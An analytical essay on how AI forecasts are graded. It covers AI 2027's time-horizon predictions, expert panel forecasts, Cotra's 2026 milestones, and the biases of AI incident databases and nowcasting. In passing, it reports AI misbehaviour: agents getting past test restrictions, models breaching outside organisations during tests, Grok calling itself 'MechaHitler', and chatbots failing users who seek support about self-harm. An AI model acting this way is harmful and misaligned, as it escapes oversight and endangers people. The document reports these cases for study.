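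The published forecast should be graded using 0.66, because that was the curve readers could hold the forecasters to. The 1.04 is more informative about the model, but is little help in judging its most important assumption, which is that growth may be *superexponential*, with each doubling of the time horizon needing less progress in computing power and algorithms than the last. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the original model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. His newer model gives about 90% to superexponential growth. He also said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth is not very sensitive to past data. Exponential and superexponential curves can look alike at first, so a good match in 2025 is weak evidence that growth will be superexponential.

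The AI 2027 forecast has also had several versions, so anyone who grades it has to say which one they mean, just as they do with a benchmark. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described the original model. Lifland changed the model in May 2025 after feedback, which made his forecasts somewhat later. He told AXRP that two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had helped him find faults in it. The project published a replacement model at the end of the year.

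The scenario also differs from what its writers believed. Lifland said the whole team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the takeoff, but his own median for superhuman programming was 2030. The scenario reaches that point in March 2027, so his median implied about 35–40% of the scenario's pace. If the pace stayed constant, progress at 65% would be slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland expected. The comparison is rough because he never assumed a constant pace.

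### A starting point that moved

One of the scenario's lowest grades was for its forecast of how much AI would speed up software research at AI companies. No one can observe this speed-up directly, and by February 2026 the forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025, partly because of a METR trial of AI programming tools published after the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the beginning of the year.

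Suppose the scenario has AI multiplying the speed of research by 1.2 in April and 1.4 in December, and the forecasters later decide that the real figures were 1.0 and 1.2. The multiplier rose by the predicted 0.2, but a grader who measures from the original April figure of 1.2 would find no progress. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that the scenario had "arguably" been graded too harshly for this reason.

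The reply is partly right, because comparing an old starting value with a new outcome is the same mistake as comparing a TH1 forecast with a TH1.1 result. But the original starting value was also a claim about the world, and it now looks wrong. The fairest grade would report the wrong level and the roughly correct growth separately, which a single multiplier cannot do.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague raised the overall estimate to about 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had also changed the set of predictions, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and splitting the estimate of research speed-up into one for public AI models and one for internal ones. Dropping the inaccurate SWE-bench prediction would by itself raise the average, while dropping successful computing predictions would tend to lower it.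 To measure how much closer actual progress had come to the forecast, someone would have to grade the same predictions at both dates.

The worst miss in the August grading was the forecast of public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the forecasters used. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters usually start to doubt a measure only after it gives a result they didn't predict.

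They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI development will go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a capability that arrives later than predicted no longer counts against the forecast.

### Forecasters as their own judges

Judges have the most freedom when a prediction has no number. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged most of their own qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they acknowledged several weaknesses. They noted that one passage about how companies train AI was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it. They also reported that the leading US companies were no more than two months apart, while their scenario had put the leader's rivals three to nine months behind.

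Readers still found some grades too generous. One pointed out that the project's graph seemed to give Agent-1, the scenario's fictional AI model of late 2025, an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. No real model was close to that, yet the forecasters had graded the passages about Agent-1 as mostly correct. Another reader objected to the claim that bioweapon capabilities were "on track", which rested on OpenAI and Anthropic having raised their own risk levels. Raising a risk level as a precaution is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability. According to this reader, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had said only that it expected future models to reach the higher level.

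A third reader noticed that the grading had left out a prediction. This reader took the scenario to mean that companies would keep their best models to themselves for months, but in practice customers seemed to get them within weeks. One of the forecasters agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained more broadly that nobody can grade the claims about whether AI systems share human goals until something goes badly wrong.

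The August update contains another judgement call. The scenario had the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company. The Epoch index put the gap at about four months. The forecasters called their prediction basically right and said the index probably understates the gap, because no Chinese model seemed to match what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do four months earlier. The argument is sensible, but it moves the outcome towards the forecast. They did accept that the scenario's account of China bringing its AI companies together in mid-2026 had not come true.

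Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical criticisms and changed the model, but he rejected the argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. Grading cannot settle the disagreement about value, because a forecast can have the wrong numbers and still help people prepare.

Partial credit gives self-graders even more discretion over their scores. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses for its ten forecasts from 2025. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they count as half and 70% if they count as hits. The report's publishers warn readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion and give a reason for every verdict so that others can disagree.

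Counting correct predictions can also hide a single error that makes the whole forecast wrong. Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's older forecast of when developers would have enough computing power for human-level AI. She came close on spending and on the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. Alexander puts the real rate at 200%, a big enough difference to throw off the whole estimate. Her figure came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task that turned out to be easy, and progress on harder tasks can be ten times as fast.

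### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). The institute grades the forecasts, so the forecasters don't judge themselves.

For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

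That conclusion is probably right, but one score on a small set of problems is not much evidence. For example, a score of 33% on 15 problems means five solved, and the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast of 14% lies just outside that interval. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If testers tried three such models and reported only the best score, that score would be five or more about 14% of the time.

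The problems on LiveCodeBench Pro also change over time. The institute acknowledges that later sets could produce lower scores, so the final verdict depends on which set the judge uses.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel also forecast the longest 80% METR time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The panel answered in April and May, so the experts expected the horizon to double in about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. That trend would take the horizon from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of the year, while the faster trend since 2023 would take it to about 5.3. METR fitted both trends to 50% horizons, so they are only a rough guide to 80% horizons.

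TH1.1 may not settle this question. Going by the ratios in METR's original paper, the suite's 16-hour limit for 50% horizons corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2.7 to 4 hours, and all three forecasts are in that range. For a model with as flat a curve as Claude Opus 4.6's, the limit would correspond to only 1.6 hours.

The experts' answers can be checked for consistency before any outcome is known. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. But if the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept growing at the rate they expected for that year, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. The superforecasters said 2028, which fits their own short-term forecast better, and the public said 2037. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. They may also have answered the question about 2026 by extending a trend and the question about eight hours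 by intuition.

Another error was in how the Forecasting Research Institute reported a forecast. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict how other people would later judge AI progress, not to give their own probabilities. Anyone who graded the answers as *Introducing LEAP* first presented them would have been grading a forecast the panellists had not made. The institute revised the presentation after readers objected, and titotal later published a full explanation of the mistake.

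### Cotra's early score for 2026

Cotra finished third in AI Digest's survey even though she overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, but concluded that this made no difference because she had just multiplied the starting figure she was given.

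In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year, among them a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast matched the trend. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, which suggests that her forecast will be close, as will any other that extended the trend. Her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was bolder, since *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the trend as somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March she already considered 24 hours much too conservative.

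She also listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored these forecasts early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
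|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
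| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The mathematics paper was the hardest to judge. In the previous couple of months, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software had verified. Cotra announced that her forecast had failed, but several people replied that AI agents could not explain such results well enough to write the paper on their own. Her wording was "write a paper", though she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She decided that AI had done the task in spirit but might not do it literally even by December.

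A second problem with the wording is the phrase "could get published". Nobody has to submit a paper, so a judge has to guess what an editor would decide. Cotra's 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no.

Fable thought that an AI had probably already organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought that this had probably not happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol but called the question unclear. Whether her forecasts look good depends on how the party and the paper are graded. If the other August verdicts were final, with the visual novel done and the video not done, her average Brier score over the ten tasks would be between 0.10 and 0.22. Someone whose 80% and 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would expect 0.16.

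The Slay the Spire 2 forecast changed slightly between the two posts. The standard was a top player's win rate in January, but in August it was the win rate of a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is probably easier to match. The agents Cotra found were well short of either standard, so the change didn't affect the grade, but a scorecard should quote the original wording.

Scoring early also tends to make progress look fast. A task can be marked as a success as soon as AI does it, but can't be marked as a failure until December, so the first results are all successes. Cotra also reviewed her forecasts because news from mathematics seemed to have overturned one of them. Her estimate that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted may need to come down by the end of the year.

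### Which verdicts survive

The table shows which of the main claims from the four scorecards hold under every reasonable reading of the record.

| Verdict | Range across the readings | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The survey underestimated AI revenue | Outcome 1.4 to 1.9 times the forecast | Yes |
| The survey underestimated Cybench | 18 to 20 points too low | Yes |
| The survey overestimated SWE-bench Verified | 1 to 7 points too high | Yes |
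| The survey underestimated OSWorld | 6 to 13 points too low, on tasks that changed | Probably |
| The survey was almost exactly right on RE-Bench | From 0.12 too high to 0.03 too low | No |
| Progress overall was slower than in AI 2027 | 58% to 90% of the scenario's pace | Yes |
| Time horizons grew more slowly than in AI 2027 | 66% to 104% of the scenario's pace | No |
| Experts underestimated LiveCodeBench Pro | Forecast of 14%, result of 33% on one small set | Probably |
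| AI beat Cotra's forecast on the mathematics paper | Yes for the mathematics, no for the writing | No |

Graders can establish the direction of a forecast's error more often than its size. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, by every overall figure its forecasters published, but those figures are too far apart to show whether actual progress was 10% or 42% slower. The forecasters graded themselves and presumably had an incentive to make the scenario look accurate, so an outside judge would be more likely to find that progress was even slower than to find that it was faster than predicted.

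## Forecasts about AI incidents and the records that test them

Some forecasts are about what AI systems will do in the world, not how they will score on a test. Someone might predict that AI agents will carry out a serious cyberattack next year, or that harm from chatbots will double. People usually check such a forecast against a database of *incidents*, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database (AIID), had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

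That is a rise of 55%, but it does not necessarily mean that AI did more harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how likely people are to report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use does harm.

### From event to entry

Before an event can count for or against a forecast, somebody has to notice it and make it public. An editor or a piece of software then has to decide that it meets the database's definition and give it a date and a category. Events drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. Suppose 100 events happen in a year, people notice half of them, half of those become public, and editors record 80% of the public ones:

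100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20 entries

If every noticed event became public the next year, perhaps because of a new law, the database would have 40 entries. The share of events recorded would rise from 20% to 40%, and a forecast of twice as many incidents would look correct even though the number of events hadn't changed.

The definition excludes some events that matter a lot for capability forecasts. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also normally exclude failures confined to testing.

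These rules make sense for a record of harm, but under them the AIID would usually leave out a test in which an AI agent gets past most of its restrictions before a built-in safeguard stops it. Such a test may reveal more about what AI can do than many deepfake scams. An MIT tracker that classifies AIID entries lists no more than a few percent of them in any year as occurring before deployment.

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and editors could record one incident or one for each family. Entries therefore differ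 greatly in scale. One AIID entry from 2026 covers a Canadian woman who reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake scam, while another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

### Three databases

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system is largely automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't.

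The third database, AIAAIC, covers "incidents and controversies" related to AI, algorithms and automation. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), anyone can submit a case to AIAAIC or the AIID, and both review submissions before publishing them. The paper lists 905 entries in AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID on 5 May 2024.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
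| What it covers | Alleged harm and near harm | Actual harm, with plausible future harm listed as hazards | Incidents and controversies |
| Where cases come from | Submissions and editors' research, mostly from news | News articles, found automatically | Submissions, mostly from public reports |
| Several reports of one event | Editors attach them to one entry | Software groups them, but late articles may become new entries | not given |
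| Latest count | 362 for 2025 | 435 in one month at the start of 2026 | 905 in total by May 2024 |

The OECD's count has recently averaged more than 300 AI incidents a month, or over 3,600 a year, which is about ten times the AIID's rate. A forecast of 1,000 AI incidents in a year would therefore be far too high if checked against the AIID and far too low if checked against the OECD's count.

Much of the gap comes from how the databases treat repeated coverage. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will likely appear as a separate event. If someone sues a company a month after an accident, the lawsuit could become a new entry in the OECD monitor, whereas AIID editors would add it to the original incident.

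Databases also change their methods, which can disrupt a trend just as a benchmark revision can. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its earlier entries. The second version of the AIID's guide, dated 1 October 2026, allows editors to record both an influence campaign and separate events within it. If editors previously recorded each campaign only once, the count could now rise without any more campaigns taking place.

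### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps, but existing laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them as of May 2026 and found AI-specific reporting duties in only three places.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | High-risk duties postponed |
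| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | From 2027 |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for such systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so national authorities will probably receive few of these reports before then.

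None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. EU reports go to different bodies, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. Suppose a forecasting question is whether any company will report a loss-of-control incident under SB 53 in 2027. A company could file such a report without the question's judge learning of it, and the question would resolve "no".

Companies also have reasons not to volunteer information. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, the AIID's founder noted that companies need to catalogue their products' failures to improve them, but that the same data raises questions of product liability. The AIID has tried to collect responses from the companies involved in its incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, describes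 very few official responses. Because the media reports gave limited detail about the incidents themselves, the paper studied how society had reacted to them.

### How late the record fills

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Most of the events were not new. The table sorts the first 122 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1592, by the event date in the database.

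| Date of event | Entries | Share of dated entries |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 41 | 34% |
| January to April 2026 | 31 | 26% |
| 2025 | 37 | 31% |
| 2024 or earlier | 10 | 8% |
| No date | 3 | |

Editors added these events to the database over three months, but only about a third of the dated ones had happened in that period. One of the oldest was the wrongful arrest of a Maryland woman in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Editors added it nearly five years later.

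Late entries change how accurate a forecast looks, even for years that seemed complete. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AIID had been growing by about 50% a year. Extending that trend from 233 incidents in 2024 gives a forecast of 350 for 2025. Stanford's AI Index reported 362 incidents for 2025, and Our World in Data (2026) dates its copy of the series 20 April 2026. Measured against 362, the forecast was 3% too low. But the 37 incidents from 2025 in the table were added later. If incidents are counted by the year they happened, these raise the total to about 399, and the forecast becomes 12% too low. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the AIID keeps updating its figures for past years.

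The number of incidents added in a period is an even worse guide to how many occurred. Atherton counted 108 additions from November 2025 to January 2026, and the ID numbers imply 109 in the next three months. The later rise from 109 to 148 is an increase of 36%, but 15 of the new entries concern manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports about the country's election and searched earlier local coverage for cases that the foreign press had missed. Without those entries, the increase would be 22%. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he happened to research.

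Delays within companies add to this. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. A judge asked on 1 July whether any such breach had happened by the end of June would have said no, and would have had to reverse that answer a month later. Even the AIID's summer roundup, published on 11 August, left several notable AI-agent cases from late July for the next edition.

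An incident enters the database after two delays, one from the event to the first public report and another from that report to the database entry. The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes figures for the first under "Reporting Lag" in its *Apps and Summaries*. A forecaster predicting the incident count also needs figures for the second, because editors may add an incident long after newspapers covered it.

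### Estimating what is missing

Epidemiologists have a similar problem during an outbreak, when many recent cases haven't reached the health authorities yet. They estimate the eventual total by *nowcasting*. In its simplest form:

estimated total = known count ÷ share usually known by then

If a database has 60 incidents for a quarter, and editors have usually recorded 60% of a quarter's incidents by this point, the estimated total is 100. If the true share is 50%, the total would be 120, and if it is 75%, the total would be 80.

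The correction is much less reliable for recent events. If 10 incidents are known and that is usually 10% of the total, the estimate is again 100, but it would be 200 if the true share were 5%. Chance also matters more when the count is this small. If incidents occur at random, a count of 10 is compatible with an average of about 5 to 18, so the estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 50 to 180 even if the 10% is exactly right.

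The usual share also has to stay the same. A project like the Kosovo search adds many old events at once, which makes past delays look longer than future ones are likely to be. A new reporting law could shorten future delays. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies nowcasting to the AIID and cautions that the results describe patterns of reporting, not the true rate of incidents. Events that never become public are missing from the delay data too, so nowcasting can't recover them. McGregor, who worked on the project, concluded in his talk that nowcasting is possible but "super hard".

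Comparing two databases can give some idea of how many events both have missed. Suppose database A has 60 entries, database B has 50, and 20 events appear in both. A contains 20 of B's 50 events, or 40%. If A also recorded 40% of all events, the total is 60 ÷ 0.4, or 150. The general formula is:

estimated total = entries in A × entries in B ÷ entries in both

Together the databases contain 90 different events, so this estimate implies that both missed another 60.

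The method assumes that events in one database are no more likely than other events to appear in the second. That is a poor assumption for AI incidents, since the main databases all rely heavily on the news. Suppose there were actually 300 events, the press covered half of them, and each database picked independently from the covered half. The expected overlap would still be 20 and the estimate 150. The method would correctly estimate the number of incidents in the news but miss the other 150.

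Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If an analyst recognises only 15 of the 20 shared events because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to 200. The overlap will also be too small if editors look for cases that other databases lack. An analyst comparing the AIID with the OECD monitor would first have to merge duplicates and apply one definition to both. After that, 150 is best treated as a rough minimum if both databases draw on the same news.

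### What a rise in incidents can mean

Even a complete count would not be a measure of capability. The number of recorded incidents depends on three factors:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share recorded

AIID incidents rose by 55% in 2025. If AI use doubled that year and editors recorded the same share of incidents as before, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 20%, incidents per use rose by about 29%.

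Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user sought support about it. The answer for 2025 depends on what they count.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
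| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of the relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Most of the OECD's 77 entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem. The last two rows are estimates based on OpenAI's figures. The company said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it compared how often successive models gave acceptable responses. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots and combined them with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots. They estimated that harmful conversations had increased, but that relevant conversations had tripled, so the average conversation had become safer.

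A forecast that chatbots would become more dangerous in 2025 is therefore right on every row but the last. The last row is the closest to what most people would mean by "more dangerous", but it is among the least certain, because OpenAI was assessing its own models and other companies may not have made the same improvements. If a third of the 2025 conversations were with other companies' chatbots, and those hadn't improved at all, the harmful share would be about 42%, still well below 60%. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the evidence can't settle the question.

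To learn about capability, a forecaster has to look at individual incidents and ask what changed. An incident may show that AI can now do something it couldn't do before. It may also involve an old ability that is used more widely, as when a larger fleet of robotaxis has more accidents. In other cases the company gave a system too much authority. According to an AIID entry from May 2026, Meta's support chatbot reportedly enabled takeovers of prominent Instagram accounts, which is evidence of weak safeguards but little evidence of how capable the chatbot was. And sometimes, as in Kosovo, incidents are found because someone searched more thoroughly.

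Growing press attention to AI may explain part of the rise in recorded incidents. The OECD observes on its website that incidents seem to be getting more media coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A database built from news articles will probably grow when the press writes more about AI in general. The falling share doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

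### When there is no report

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents. Strictly, it is weak evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the event was to reach the record. If p is the probability that an event happened, judged before checking the database, and r is the chance that the database would contain it by now if it had, then finding no entry changes the probability to:

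p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr)

If an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and such events have a 20% chance of being recorded in an incident database, finding no record of it lowers the probability that it happened only to 44%. If the chance of being recorded is 90%, as it might be for a fatal robotaxi crash in a large American city, the probability falls to 9%. These figures assume that the database contains no false entries.

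An empty record is stronger evidence against a forecast of many incidents than against a forecast of few. Suppose somebody predicted ten incidents of a certain kind, each with an independent 20% chance of being recorded. If the forecast was correct, the chance that none of the ten was recorded is about 11%, so an empty record would count heavily against it. But if one company is responsible for all ten and keeps them secret, the chances aren't independent, and the empty record is much weaker evidence.

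Entries can also be wrong, because the AIID records allegations without determining whether they are true. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the incident, so even a "yes" answer to a forecast question may not be final.

### Grok and "MechaHitler"

*AI 2027* forecast that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its examples were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

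When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it called Grok's behaviour a potential counterexample but did not reach a clear verdict. A footnote to the forecast had excluded cases in which users prompted or encouraged the AI to say such things. Grok was partly responding to users and partly acting on its own, and the footnote had no rule for mixed cases.

Nobody disputes that the posts existed in this case. The disagreement is about how to classify them, so a longer wait or a more complete database would not resolve it. The timing is also open to argument, because the forecast appears in the scenario's section on late 2025. A strict reader could say that an episode in July came too early to count, while someone who reads the forecast as a claim about the whole year would include it.

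The footnote was a reasonable attempt to separate a failure of the AI from a trick by the user. But almost everything a chatbot says is a response to a user. A clearer rule might have counted an incident if the chatbot produced similar messages for several users who hadn't asked for them. A judge could then examine the posts and apply the rule, or at least estimate the probability that the episode qualified, as with any other disputed yes/no outcome.

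Using an incident database would have avoided the question of prompting, but only by changing the forecast. The scenario was about how chatbots behave when nobody is trying to cause trouble. The AIID covers both deliberate misuse and unintended failure, so an episode can qualify regardless of who provoked it. For example, McGregor's slides list an older case, the racist messages of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, under security incidents, in which the AI system is the target. A count that includes such cases measures how often chatbots cause trouble, including when someone provokes them.

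The forecast was also hard to confirm. Even if MechaHitler had never happened, a judge would have needed some assurance that no comparable episode had occurred in private conversations. The AI Futures Project could have specified *publicly reported* incidents, which would have been less interesting to forecast but much easier to check.

### Better questions about incidents

A good forecasting question about AI incidents needs to name the database and the date of the copy used to resolve it, as in "How many incidents dated 2027 will the AI Incident Database (AIID) contain on 1 April 2028?" Anyone can check the answer later because the AIID publishes downloadable snapshots. Without those details, a question like "How many AI incidents will there be in 2027?" has no definite answer. The question should also count incidents rather than reports, since the AIID had 6,173 reports in May 2026, several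 times its number of incidents.

This question is partly a forecast of how much work the AIID's editors will do, which is acceptable as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of harm. Anyone can submit an incident, so a forecaster who had predicted a high number could also raise the count by sending in old cases. Editors review submissions, but they would have no reason to reject a genuine incident because of who submitted it.

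A severity threshold should make the count less dependent on the editors, since a death is more likely than a minor scam to reach the news. MIT's tracker lets users select incidents above a chosen level of harm. A language model assigns the levels, and MIT says its ratings match those of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. That is reasonable for a research tool, but a forecasting question should still specify the version of the classifier or name a person to settle borderline cases.

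Severe incidents are rare, so the yearly count can change a lot by chance. If the underlying rate is 9 a year, the count will usually fall between 4 and 15. A rise from 9 to 14 would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had grown, even though it is an increase of more than half.

For forecasts about safety, a rate is better than a count. McGregor uses the example of self-driving cars. Companies are deploying them more widely, but he says they are becoming safer per mile. Mengesha and colleagues provide a template for questions about rates: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the people or systems at risk, O is what exposes them to the danger, R is the harmful event and T is the period. For example, a forecaster might ask how many injury crashes robotaxis will have per million miles driven without a human driver in 2027.

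This works only where somebody publishes both numbers. Official crash filings make it feasible for cars. It is much harder for cyberattacks, because attackers don't declare their activity and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that the evidence was insufficient for either. A forecast of the rate of AI-assisted cyberattacks will probably be hard to check at its deadline for the same reason.

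Finally, the organisers can resolve the question twice, once soon after the deadline and again a year or two later. The first result gives forecasters quick feedback, and the second counts events that companies disclosed late. About 92% of the dated entries in the AIID's summer batch concerned events from 2025 or 2026, so a second resolution about 18 months after the event would probably catch most of what the database will ever record. The share it catches is likely to be lower than 92%, because the number of incidents has been growing and older years had fewer to add.

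Organisers need to announce both resolution dates in advance and ask for a separate forecast for each. Otherwise someone who expects an event to happen but stay secret for a year doesn't know which answer to give. Forecasters can also use the two results to correct the next year's early count. If the AIID contains 300 incidents for 2027 at the first date and 400 at the second, three-quarters were known by the first date, and forecasters can assume the same share for 2028.

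## Whether benchmark forecasts hold for real work

Suppose a forecaster had predicted in 2025 that the best AI model would have a 50% time horizon of 12 hours by February 2026. The forecast would have been right, since METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. But its accuracy wouldn't show that AI could do half of the jobs that take a software company's staff a day and a half, because that conclusion also depends on what METR's test measures and how typical its tasks are.

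### From a score to a job

The inference has three premises, and each needs its own test.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The forecaster predicted the score correctly | Compare the forecast with the score on a stated version and harness |
| The score measures the ability | Give the model new tasks of the same kind and have experts judge the finished work |
| The ability carries over to work that nobody selected for a test | Draw a random sample of real assignments and count how many the model completes |

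A correct benchmark score can still be a poor measure of how well a model does real work. SWE-bench accepts a repair to a program if it passes automatic tests, but the people who maintain the program also care about readable code and the project's conventions. According to a short summary of METR's research, *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written repairs that had passed. Some Google employees found the company's Gemini 4 Argon model uneven at programming despite its high benchmark scores, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

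Assuming that the ability carries over to ordinary work is a bigger step. METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes at length. A computer has to be able to score every task, so few call for value judgements. None involves working or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces it can be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

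Task length may not predict how hard other kinds of work are for AI. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

AI companies have begun to publish data on the work their staff give to AI agents, which allows a rough test of the last premise. In November 2026, Naam used such data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Based on benchmarks, he expected tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

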